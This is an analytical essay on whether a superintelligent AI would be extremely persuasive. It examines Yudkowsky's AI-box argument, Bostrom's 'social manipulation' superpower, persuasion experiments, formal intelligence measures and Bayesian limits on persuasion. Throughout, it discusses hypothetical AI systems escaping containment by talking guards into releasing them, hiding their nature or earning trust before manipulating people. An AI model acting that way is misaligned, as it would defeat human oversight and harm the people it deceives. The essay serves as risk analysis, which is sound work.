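# Whether extreme intelligence would bring an extreme power to persuade people

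## What the claim says and how persuasion is measured

Extreme persuasion, or superpersuasion, means changing what people believe, want or do far more effectively than the best human persuaders can. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, to have this power. The claim is that such a system could talk people into almost anything.

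The claim matters because an AI that cannot yet act in the world could convince people to act for it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) presents this as the dramatic version of the worry. Even if its makers cut the AI off from money, machinery and the open internet, it may still be able to recruit anyone it can send words to. Any plan to contain a dangerous system assumes that the people who communicate with it can keep refusing its requests.

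### Who asserts it and who denies it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, gave the claim its strongest form in 2002. He was arguing against a proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless because a mind that thinks faster and better than a human can probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He imagined an opponent objecting that a person can always refuse to let the AI out, and replied that the AI would make that person want to let it out.

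Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public, lists social manipulation among the powers of a superintelligent system. Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the book, parodies the reasoning in a piece on the site Idle Words, also titled *Superintelligence*, in which the machine wins us over "through devious modeling of what our emotions and intellect are like".

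On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli prints the post beside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk expects "super persuasive super intelligences" to get the better of many people, possibly including himself.

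Altman's forecast is about the order in which abilities arrive, so it does not directly support the claim. If AI can become superhuman at persuasion before it becomes superhuman in general intelligence, then superhuman persuasion does not require great general intelligence. A chatbot that persuades people better than humans do today would support Altman's forecast, but it would not show how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be.

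The best-known denial comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Wiblin had just granted that there are limits to prediction and manipulation however clever a machine becomes, though he said nobody knows exactly where they lie. Caplan added that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not construct "10 words that will make me kill myself", since "Words don't work that way." Wiblin agreed. In context, Caplan's remark illustrates that some limit exists but doesn't establish where it is.

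### What counts as persuasion

Intelligence here means skill at thinking, which includes learning, reasoning, planning and predicting. Another common definition is the ability to achieve goals, but that would make the claim true by definition, because persuading a guard is a goal and any system that failed at it would count as less intelligent. Under the narrower definition, it remains an open question whether greater skill at thinking makes a system more persuasive. The breadth of the thinking also matters. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that a calculator from the 1980s is already, in a sense, smarter than any human, yet nobody worries about its power to persuade.

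Persuasion means changing what a person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Sources define these terms differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits persuasion to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also counts deception, relationship-building, capturing attention and even founding new ideologies as persuasion. The broader definition is the right one for judging catastrophic risks, since a hostile system would have little reason to stay honest. Experiments in which the AI argues mainly with facts therefore test only part of the persuasion relevant to those risks.

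*Artificial Influence* (2023) widens the term in another direction by counting any case in which an AI alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Its example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no such aim. Cases like this are real persuasion but weak evidence for the claim. They show that a conversation can leave someone with a startling belief, whereas an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement would have to produce one particular belief in one particular person.

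Payment, threats and force are also different from persuasion, though people usually use words to offer payment or make threats. Yudkowsky made this distinction in the rules for a role-play of the sealed-AI scenario, in which one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. The AI player may promise anything inside the story, but may not offer the other player real money or send real thugs. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count either.

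A workable test is whether the person would still act without anything the persuader can really deliver. Someone who drives a van across the country for $5,000 has taken a job, but if the money never existed, the driver has been manipulated. The same distinction separates a bluffed threat from a real one. Knowledge is harder to classify. A superintelligence might have a genuine cure for a disease to trade, and a doctor who frees it in exchange has made a bargain, but the doctor first had to believe that the cure was genuine and the bargain safe.

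Not everyone separates persuasion from incentives. *Artificial Influence*, following the psychologist Carl Hovland, lists the ability to offer incentives such as money among the things that make a communicator effective. The distinction is still useful because stories of catastrophe often mix the two. For example, an AI that hires strangers with stolen money may be very dangerous, but it doesn't need to be more persuasive than an ordinary employer.

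### Five questions that split the claim

The question "Could it talk people into almost anything?" has no single answer because it doesn't specify which people, which act, which channel, how much time is allowed or how reliably the persuasion must work. Specifying these details often shows that two people who seem to disagree do not. It also shows which claims were too vague to test.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a set of rules for judging whether a new model is too dangerous to release. It defined the highest level of persuasion risk as a model able to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest. That definition leaves some details of the claim unspecified, but researchers running an experiment have to specify them all. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had chatbots and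 human persuaders argue for British policies to study participants.

| | Which people | Which act | Channel | Time | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One gatekeeper, resolved to refuse | Freeing an AI | Text | Two hours or more | "Probably" |
| Caplan to 80,000 Hours | Caplan | Suicide | Ten words | Seconds | Never |
| OpenAI, top level | Almost anyone | Acting against their own interest | Any content a model can generate | Not stated | Nearly always |
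| Altman's forecast | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Better than humans |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Study participants | Changing a rating of a policy | Text chat | 14 minutes (median) | An average shift |

The claims in the first two rows are compatible. Someone can believe both that no ten words would make Caplan commit suicide and that a few hours of conversation would get some gatekeepers to open some boxes. To contradict Yudkowsky, a sceptic has to argue that persuasion would fail even over hours of conversation, in which the persuader can see what fails and try something else.

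The last column interacts with the first. Suppose a persuader succeeds with one person in a thousand. That rate is close to useless against a single named guard. But if any stranger will do, and the persuader can approach 5,000 of them independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 per cent. Needing several people at once lowers the chance of success. With even odds on each of five committee members, the chance of persuading all five is about 3 per cent. So the answer to "can an AI persuade people to do this?" may be yes or no for the same act and the same skill, depending on who gets to choose the target. This calculation leaves out the consequences of failure, which may be serious, since any of the thousands who refuse can raise the alarm.

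### Ladders of persuasive power

By 2026, people debating the claim had begun to sort the possibilities by strength. One such ladder has five rungs:

1. Below an ordinary person. The system can explain a well-supported idea convincingly, but a friend or a decent salesman does better on most other things.
2. An ordinary person with a stake in the result, such as a relative who badly wants a favour or the best salesman at a local car dealer.
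3. A charismatic leader, who gives followers aims they would never have had and gets some of them to devote their lives to these.
4. Beyond any human. In one form, the system applies a leader's gifts to a great many people at once, with a separate message for each. In a stranger form, close to hypnosis, it gets individuals to do some things they would never normally do, by means that onlookers cannot follow.
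5. Arbitrary control of behaviour. The right words or noises make a person do anything the body is capable of.

The rungs are very unevenly spaced. Humans have already reached the second and third. The first form of the fourth requires no new skill with a single listener, only many copies of the persuader and access to an audience. The fifth would require working out which input produces which movement for a given brain, and experience in sales or politics brings no one closer to that. Someone can consistently expect AI to reach the third rung soon and never reach the fifth.

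Linch measures AI persuasion against people, using four tiers. The first is the median human, the second is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson selling, and the third is the best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person. The fourth is superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. In October 2026, Linch guessed that AI was between the first and second tiers. Six weeks later, Tadepalli looked at much the same experiments and called frontier models "superhuman at persuasion" on paper. They disagree less about the facts than these ratings suggest, since both see strong results in the laboratory and weak ones outside it. Linch bases a rating of persuasion as a whole on the weak results, while Tadepalli rates only the conversations in studies and then asks why results elsewhere are different.

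The lowest level on the persuasion scale in OpenAI's framework was content as persuasive as a low-quality article. "Medium" meant typical human work, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a talk with a random stranger, and "high" meant the influence of a "country-wide change agent". The rationale was that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce content up to its own level at almost no cost. Even a "medium" model would therefore amount to a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

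OpenAI no longer rates persuasion on that ladder. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped specifically evaluating its models for persuasion after recent ones had reached "medium". It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

### Low-rung evidence under high-rung names

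Words like "superpersuasion" cover everything from the upper part of the second rung to the top of the ladder, and evidence about the lower rungs is often presented as if it were about higher ones. In 2025, Jack Clark used the heading "Superpersuasion is here" in *Import AI 414* for his account of a well-designed experiment. 1,242 Americans took a quiz of trivia and forecasting questions, some of them while chatting with either a paid human or an AI model. The AI was better at steering people toward both right and wrong answers. It would be fair to say that the AI was at first more persuasive than motivated amateurs, since the human persuaders were other participants trying to earn a bonus, and people grew harder to persuade as the quiz went on. The participants were also only choosing quiz answers, often on matters where they had no settled view.

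The second example is The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), which said the year had proved Altman right. Its main evidence was several deaths. Teenagers died by suicide after intense exchanges with chatbots, and a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man had a fatal fall on his way to meet a chatbot persona at a made-up address. Lawsuits over some of the deaths allege that the chatbots contributed, which OpenAI denies in the case against it.

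The acts could rank near the top of any scale of what people can be persuaded to do. But the people were unusually vulnerable and very few among a huge number of users, and some of the relationships had lasted months. According to the article itself, much of the danger lay in chatbots confirming what users already felt or believed. That is a serious harm, but it is poor evidence of a power to persuade a chosen person to do a chosen act. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also infers too much from such cases when it takes them as clear evidence that humans are "hackable".

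Sceptics make the reverse error. They refute the fifth rung, usually with something like Caplan's ten words, and then speak as if they had also refuted the third and fourth.

### How experiments put a number on persuasion

Most recent studies of AI persuasion measure movement on a scale. In the first experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI or a human whose task was to bring them round. The conversation ran for between two and ten exchanges, after which they rated the same stance again. A control group had a neutral chat with an AI about something non-political. The effect, in percentage points (pp), is

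*average agreement after the persuasive conversation − average agreement after the neutral one,*

with a statistical adjustment for where each person started and which issue they discussed.

People change their ratings for reasons that have nothing to do with the argument, such as thinking again or having given their first answer on a whim, so subtracting each person's first rating from the second would mislead. The control group's change has to be subtracted too. If both groups start at 40, and the persuaded group ends at 53 and the control group at 43, the effect is 10 points, since 3 of the 13 would have come anyway. Some people may also change their rating out of politeness, and the control group doesn't correct for this because only the persuaded group knows which way its partner wanted it to move.

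Simon illustrates a 10-point shift with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chats with the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer, still preferring white wine. This person moves by exactly the average, and there may be few such people. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moves 10 points. It could also mean that one person in five moves 50 points and the rest do not move, or that 60 per cent move 25 points toward the persuader, 25 per cent move 20 points away, and the rest do not move. Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the same conversation, so the average is much easier to establish than the spread.

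A 10-point effect does not mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. It would move everyone across the midpoint if they all started at 45, but no one if they all started at 20. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted how many people crossed the midpoint. Of the participants who initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48 per cent itself, because some opponents would also cross the midpoint after a neutral chat.

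Relative figures can make a small difference in persuasion sound large, so they need converting back into points. Simon reports a British study of more than 42,000 participants in which conversations moved people about 10 points and were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a single written message. The written message therefore moved people about 7 points, roughly three fewer than the conversations.

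Ratings also don't directly measure what people do. *Artificial Influence* uses Hovland's distinction between opinions, the answers people usually give to a specific question, and attitudes, their inclination to approach or avoid something. It regards changes in attitude as more dangerous because they are closer to behaviour. It also warns that someone may seem persuaded and then behave exactly as before. A rating taken minutes after the conversation cannot rule that out. Some studies follow participants up later or measure real behaviour, such as donations, and those deserve more weight here. But there is no way to convert points on a policy scale into willingness to betray an employer or unlock a door.

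The average is least informative about the cases that stories of catastrophe depend on. If one participant in a thousand was so open to a particular AI that it moved them from 0 to 100, that person would raise the average by only 0.1 points. The main comparisons in Hackenburg and colleagues have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so an experiment of that size could include several such people without a detectable change in its average.

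## Testing the argument that persuasion is one more goal to achieve

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so the case for extreme persuasion starts from an argument about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky gave a compact version in a 2016 reply to Caplan. A machine that reasons from ends to means can pursue almost any end, even making paperclips. Much the same means will help with all of them: improving itself, gaining control of resources, hiding its real thoughts, and persuading its programmers that it is friendly. Persuasion stands in that list next to feats of engineering, as one more thing a capable planner would get done. Spelled out, the reasoning has five steps:

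1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
2. A changed human mind, such as a guard who now wants to open the door, is a state of the world like any other, so a system can have it as a goal.
3. Therefore a more intelligent system has more power to change a mind.
4. A superintelligence is far more intelligent than any human.
5. Therefore a superintelligence has far more power to change minds than any human has.

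Step 2 is hard to deny, since advertisers and defence lawyers try to change people's minds every day, but it doesn't establish how difficult that goal is. The weak point is the move from step 1 to step 3. If intelligence means skill at thinking, step 3 needs evidence. The mathematics behind the wider definition in step 1 does not support step 3, even though step 3 seems to follow automatically from that definition.

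The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the wider definition and turned it into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still devotes a section to their definition and notes that they examined more than 70 others.

### What a high score guarantees

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever earns reward is the goal, so a chess game, a maze and a conversation with a guard all fit the scheme. The agent's intelligence is

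Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, which amounts to a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and that never pays out more than 1 in total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
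- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments carry the most weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total.

Because V never exceeds 1, an environment can add no more than its own weight to an agent's score. Even if a program of only 1,000 bits could describe one particular guard, the door and the conversation, that environment's weight would be 2^(−1000), or about 1 in 10^301. If an agent with a very high score became unable to persuade this guard and nothing else changed, its score would drop by at most that amount.

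On Legg and Hutter's account, an agent with a very high score does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, but it can still fail in some. They describe a game in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note, so after a dozen rounds any intelligent player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots players who say yes. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and lived. Similarly, the most sensible opening message to a guard may be the one that makes this particular guard shut the agent down, and the agent cannot recover from that, however intelligent it is.

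The score also depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies from one language to another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed languages that give great weight to a world that rewards an agent normally while it follows some fixed rule, but never rewards it again once it deviates. They proved that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, can score close to the minimum under a suitable choice of language, and that any rule a computer can follow can score close to the maximum under another.

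These languages are contrived, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple ones would matter little for highly intelligent machines. Still, ranking agents this way requires first deciding which worlds count most. Legg and Hutter gave simpler worlds more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject that choice in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, because they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Someone who wants persuasion to count heavily could instead give more weight to worlds full of people. An agent would then need skill with people to score high, so its score could not be independent evidence of that skill.

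Knowledge of the actual world may matter more than the general score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents would outperform AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. For persuasion, the equivalent advantage is starting out with knowledge of people.

Defenders of the argument can include social skill in the definition of intelligence. Bostrom did so in a piece for Edge, a website of essays by scientists and philosophers, where he counted "social intuition" and wisdom as well as book-smarts. This definition supports step 3 but weakens step 4, because skill in mathematics and engineering would not be enough to call a system superintelligent. Someone would also have to check how well it deals with people, which the argument was supposed to predict.

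The argument is stronger if it rests on a correlation between abilities. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids the word "intelligence". Chalmers argues that systems with great programming ability can build systems with even greater programming ability, and that various specific reasoning abilities should also rise sharply, "absent defeaters", because they will correlate with programming ability. By similar reasoning, a system that outdoes humans at nearly everything will probably outdo them at persuasion, unless persuasion differs in some way that matters. That is reasonable to expect, but the argument doesn't show how much better than humans the system would be.

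### Reaching the ceiling and raising it

A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against another careful player. Legg and Hutter's paper has a similar example, in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. The best strategy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time, so AIXI can do no better than a child who does this.

Persuasion is closer to chess played with half of one's pieces missing. Without a queen, a rook, a bishop, a knight and four pawns, even the best player imaginable loses to a competent opponent who plays carefully, but may well beat a beginner, because beginners give pieces away. So the best achievable result depends on the opponent's mistakes as well as on the position. With a guard, it depends on how often guards make mistakes under pressure and how serious one mistake is. Unlike a chess player, who loses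 by quitting, a guard can also stop reading without losing.

The ceiling is the best result any persuader could get from a given listener through a given channel. The argument for extreme persuasion needs two separate claims: that a superintelligence would get close to the ceiling, and that the ceiling is high. Suppose the best human persuader could get one guard in twenty to open the door. If the ceiling is one in ten, a perfect persuader doubles the human rate but still fails nine times out of ten. If the ceiling is nine in ten, it succeeds nine times out of ten, and guards offer little protection. An equally intelligent machine could get either result, depending on how persuadable the guards are.

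Evidence about machines bears mostly on how close a system would get to the ceiling on persuasion, and evidence about listeners bears on how high that ceiling is. Debates go wrong when people offer one kind of evidence in place of the other. For example, when someone doubts that anybody could persuade a determined guard, a common reply is that humans cannot imagine how clever a superintelligence would be. That reply concerns the speaker's ability, but the doubt was about the listener. Sceptics make a different mistake when they take an example like Caplan's ten words, which shows only that some ceiling exists, as evidence that it is just above the best humans.

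In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts sorts tasks by how much "headroom" they seem to have, meaning the gap between human performance and the best possible performance. Fork design has little, since she reckons forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be. Weather forecasting may also have little, because chaotic systems are unpredictable however clever the forecaster is. Mental arithmetic had a lot before calculators, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads.

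As in arithmetic, a machine could avoid the failings of human persuaders, who forget what a listener said an hour ago, run out of facts, get tired and lose their temper. But if a listener's decision depends on a passing mood or a half-remembered quarrel, persuasion is more like predicting the weather, and better thinking helps less. Grace also counts contests among the tasks with a lot of headroom, because a player can always gain by being better than the opponent. But the gain disappears when both sides improve. In her example, incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence attorneys, and everything stays as it was.

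Although Grace is listing counterarguments, she guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall in the areas that will matter. She also describes a possible world in which nobody can manipulate human behaviour very far beyond what people have already explored. Which is right depends on facts about listeners that no definition of intelligence includes.

### One skill that builds the others

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* does not rest on a definition. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his sixth chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control:

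- intelligence amplification, for improving itself;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do;
- hacking, for stealing hardware and money or escaping control;
- technology research, for building weapons, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on all this.

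A skill counts as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. For social manipulation, that would mean beating the world's advertisers, political parties, churches and confidence tricksters put together. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's reasoning premise by premise and summarises the result of this chapter as the claim that the system has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, "including humans", under its control. Social manipulation is only one route to that control. The premise could be true of a system that relied on weapons and money and persuaded nobody, so someone could accept it without accepting that the system would be extremely persuasive.

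The claim connecting the six is that a system strong in one skill can build the others. An AI that is excellent at AI research but awkward with people could design itself better social skills. It would also have a reason to do so, because persuasion serves many goals, and MIRI expects a self-improving system to put such skills, like electrical engineering, ahead of skills like impressionist painting. But MIRI leaves open whether a series of improvements in programming would carry over to other abilities, such as understanding psychology. A good way to test the claim is to ask what material the system could learn from and whom it could practise on.

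### What practice on people would take

A system learning to program can practise without people, by writing a program, running it and checking whether it works. It can repeat this a million times overnight, but one learning to persuade finds out whether a message works only when a person reads it and responds.

Reading can replace some of that practice. Human writing is full of persuasion, including court speeches, sales manuals, love letters, swindlers' confessions and long public arguments in which somebody eventually gives way. A system that had learned from all of it might well know more about persuasion than any one human. But this writing mostly records what humans have tried on each other, so methods that no human has found would need testing.

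Small effects are easy to test. A researcher needs about 3,800 people per message to tell a message that works on 12 people in 100 from one that works on 10 in 100, by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). A chatbot with millions of users could run that test in an afternoon.

Persuading people to commit drastic acts is harder to practise. By the same calculation, a system would have to test each message on about 23,500 people to distinguish one that gets 2 people in 1,000 to betray their employer from one that gets 1 in 1,000. More than 99 per cent of those tested would refuse, and some would report what the chatbot had asked. A system can practise changing opinions on fewer people and without drawing attention, but it would have to rely on that skill carrying over to the acts that matter for a catastrophe.

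Thinking faster does not remove this difficulty. MIRI quotes Bostrom's estimate that hardware at least a million times faster than the brain is physically possible, and calculates that at such speed an AI could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. During a 14-minute chat, the median length in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the same machine could do about 27 years' worth of thinking, but it would still get only 14 minutes' worth of replies. MIRI concedes that a breakthrough in physics might have to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator. Persuasion similarly has to wait for the listener to respond. Running many conversations at once helps a system learn about people in general, but it cannot make one particular guard respond faster.

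Testing more people does not fill every gap in knowledge. Dominitz and Manski stress that even the randomised tests that technology companies run all the time cannot show how the same person would have responded to a different message. Suppose message A persuades half of one large random group, and message B persuades half of another. The same sort of people may fall for either message, in which case choosing the right one for each person still persuades only half. Or A may work on exactly the people on whom B fails, in which case perfect choosing persuades everyone. Both possibilities produce the same results, however large the test. The tests therefore cannot show whether a persuader would gain a lot or nothing by fitting messages to individuals.

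People who decline to take part leave a second gap. Dominitz and Manski give a rule for an outcome between 0 and 1. Without assumptions about the missing people, the range of possible averages is as wide as their share of the population. Suppose 40 per cent of a laboratory's staff agree to chat with a system, and it persuades half of them, or 20 per cent of the staff. The 60 per cent who declined might all have resisted or all have given in, so the share of the whole staff that the system could persuade in conversation lies anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Wary staff, whom a sensible employer would choose as guards, are probably over-represented among those who declined.

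Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the present kind of AI will outperform humans on problems like these, which only a different kind of data or a credible assumption can solve. But their case studies concern surveys and treatment choice, and a persuader can get around the difficulties in both. It can learn that message A works on anxious people and message B on proud people, then find out in conversation which kind of person it is talking to. If A fails, it can try B on the same person, though that person will already have heard A. And if it doesn't need to persuade anyone in particular, it can ignore people who decline to talk.

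Even AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence, would struggle to persuade a single wary listener. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI's performance converges on the best possible wherever a general agent can achieve that at all, but the proof may not cover worlds where an early mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter add that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. Bostrom's claim is therefore most plausible for a system that already talks to a great many people, and least plausible for one that has always been sealed in a box with a single guard, which is the case Yudkowsky's argument began with. A sealed system would be much better able to persuade its guard if its makers had first trained it on millions of conversations.

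### Davis's objection

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), written soon after Bostrom's book appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humanity its spectacular control over the physical world. Davis answered that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if it compared to us as an elephant does to a mouse. He also considers speed unimportant, since a machine ten times slower can do all the same things if people are willing to wait ten times as long.

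MIRI replied that Davis was attacking a stronger claim than Bostrom had made. Humans are far from omnipotent, yet they have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI would need only a similar advantage over humans. A millionfold gain in speed is also a far bigger difference than any between elephants and mice. Bostrom worries about this ability to save time because an AI would finish thousands of years of research before anyone could react.

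This reply is strong for technology but much weaker for persuasion, because the listener controls how fast persuasion can go. MIRI also says that the link Davis rejects is trivially true if "intelligence" just names a kind of power, and is content to use the word for whatever power does not depend on physical strength or on the details of one's surroundings. That definition is sensible for someone worried about AI in general, but it doesn't show that a system with power over matter would also have power over minds.

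The comparison with chimpanzees has a further problem. Grace argues that humans owe most of their power to sharing discoveries and accumulating them over generations, so that a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. If so, the human advantage over chimpanzees is weak evidence of what one clever mind can do by itself. That offers little reassurance about AI systems, since Grace expects them to be better than humans at drawing on shared knowledge. But she also lists advantages other than intelligence, including allies, social standing and evident trustworthiness. Persuasion depends on these far more than engineering does, because the same sentence has a different effect coming from a sister than from a stranger.

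An AI that people know to be dangerous therefore starts at a disadvantage. Grace describes a possible future in which AI systems are very persuasive speakers but mostly fail to gain power, because people widely understand the systems' goals. Even in that future, she sees a constant risk that people will willingly give them power. The disadvantage also shrinks if the system hides what it is, or spends months earning somebody's trust before asking for anything.

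One of Davis's points supports the side he argues against. He writes that a master manipulator would need to understand well what people consider moral, because a speaker who seems completely amoral puts people off. He considers this understanding one of the easier problems in AI, and he meant that as reassurance, since a machine that understood morality could presumably follow it. MIRI answered that a machine could understand morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. If Davis is right that this understanding is relatively easy to achieve, and MIRI is right that it doesn't make a machine good, a hostile system could fairly early acquire one of the main abilities it would need to manipulate people.

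### Whether evolution has used up the room

Some sceptics argue that natural selection has already pushed human persuasion close to its limit. Persuading others has helped people win mates, allies and food for as long as language has existed, whereas proving theorems has rarely helped anyone have more children. So it should be easy for machines to overtake humans at mathematics, which people do clumsily, but hard for them to do so at persuasion.

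The first part of this is plausible, but the conclusion also requires that evolution was able to reach the limit. Selection worked on running for far longer than on speech, and a motorcycle still outruns every animal because evolution had no way to produce an engine. MIRI makes a similar point about minds. Bostrom expects machines to have advantages such as speed, storage, exact copying and shared memory. These look hard to evolve, so their absence from nature is weak evidence that engineers can't build them. No human persuader can hold ten thousand conversations at once, remember all of them, and pass everything learned to a perfect copy.

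All these advantages belong to the persuader, so they bring a system closer to the ceiling on persuasion without raising it. Natural selection also shaped listeners. People who believed every flatterer lost food and partners to them, so the tendency to suspect others' motives should be as old as the tendency to charm. The sceptics are therefore partly right about the ceiling too.

But our ancestors developed their suspicions against persuaders who spoke face to face, belonged to the same small group or a neighbouring one, and would suffer if a lie came out. A text conversation with a stranger removes all these conditions. The persuader can't use a smile or a voice, but the listener can't watch for nerves or ask a cousin what the person is like. Old defences can fail badly against new things. A taste for sweetness served people well when sweet food was scarce, but manufacturers now sell sugar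 in concentrations no early human met. There may be forms of persuasion that are comparably stronger than anything our ancestors faced. Finding them would take trials, just as food companies needed years of tests on paying customers.

People's defences against persuasion also change much faster than their genes. Many people who once opened every email attachment have learned not to. Grace imagines a future in which "much better ads are soon met by much better immune responses". This learned resistance protects people against tricks that are used widely over a long period, but it gives little protection against a trick that succeeds the first time it is used on a single key person.

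The evolutionary argument therefore gives a reason to expect that an extremely intelligent system would outperform the best humans by less in persuasion than in arithmetic. The argument is strongest for face-to-face persuasion, which natural selection had the longest time to improve, and weakest for a persuader that can talk to everyone at once and forgets nothing, because our ancestors never competed with one.

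## Calculating how far an ideal persuader could move a listener

Economists have calculated the exact limit on how far an ideal persuader could move a listener who never makes a mistake in weighing evidence. Nobody reasons that well, but the result is a good place to start. Real people make particular kinds of mistakes, and for several of these it is possible to calculate how much the limit rises or falls.

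### A judge who makes no mistakes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both start out thinking that there is a 30 per cent chance of guilt. The judge considers a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Events then run as follows:

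1. The prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing which witnesses to call, which tests to order and what to ask the experts.
2. The judge sees how he designed it, and she knows that he wants a conviction.
3. The investigation produces a result, which the law obliges him to report honestly.
4. The judge revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, and gives her verdict.

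Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants if an investigation uncovers the whole truth. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate test, one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the defendants incriminated by this test are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

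No cleverer investigation can get more than 60. A perfect reasoner's belief after seeing evidence must, on average, equal her belief beforehand, which *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes as a fundamental property of this kind of reasoning. If the judge expected tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should already be more confident today. In the example, she ends at 50 per cent in 60 cases and at zero in 40, and the average is still 30. If she convicted 70 people, each with a belief of at least 50 per cent, the average would be at least 35, which is impossible. In general, when a listener is not yet willing to act,

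*highest possible success rate = belief at the start ÷ belief needed to act.*

How sure a listener must be before acting depends on what is at stake. A guard who thinks that wrongly freeing an AI would be 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping it locked up should open the door only when at least 99 per cent sure that this is safe. Suppose the guard starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that it is safe. The chance of persuading the guard is then at most 0.001 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1 per cent, however intelligent the persuader is.

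Being free to lie does not increase the most a persuader can gain, because a perfect reasoner gives little weight to claims the persuader could have made up. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a persuader gains at least as much in their set-up as in any other form of communication with the same listener, including those in which the persuader can say anything.

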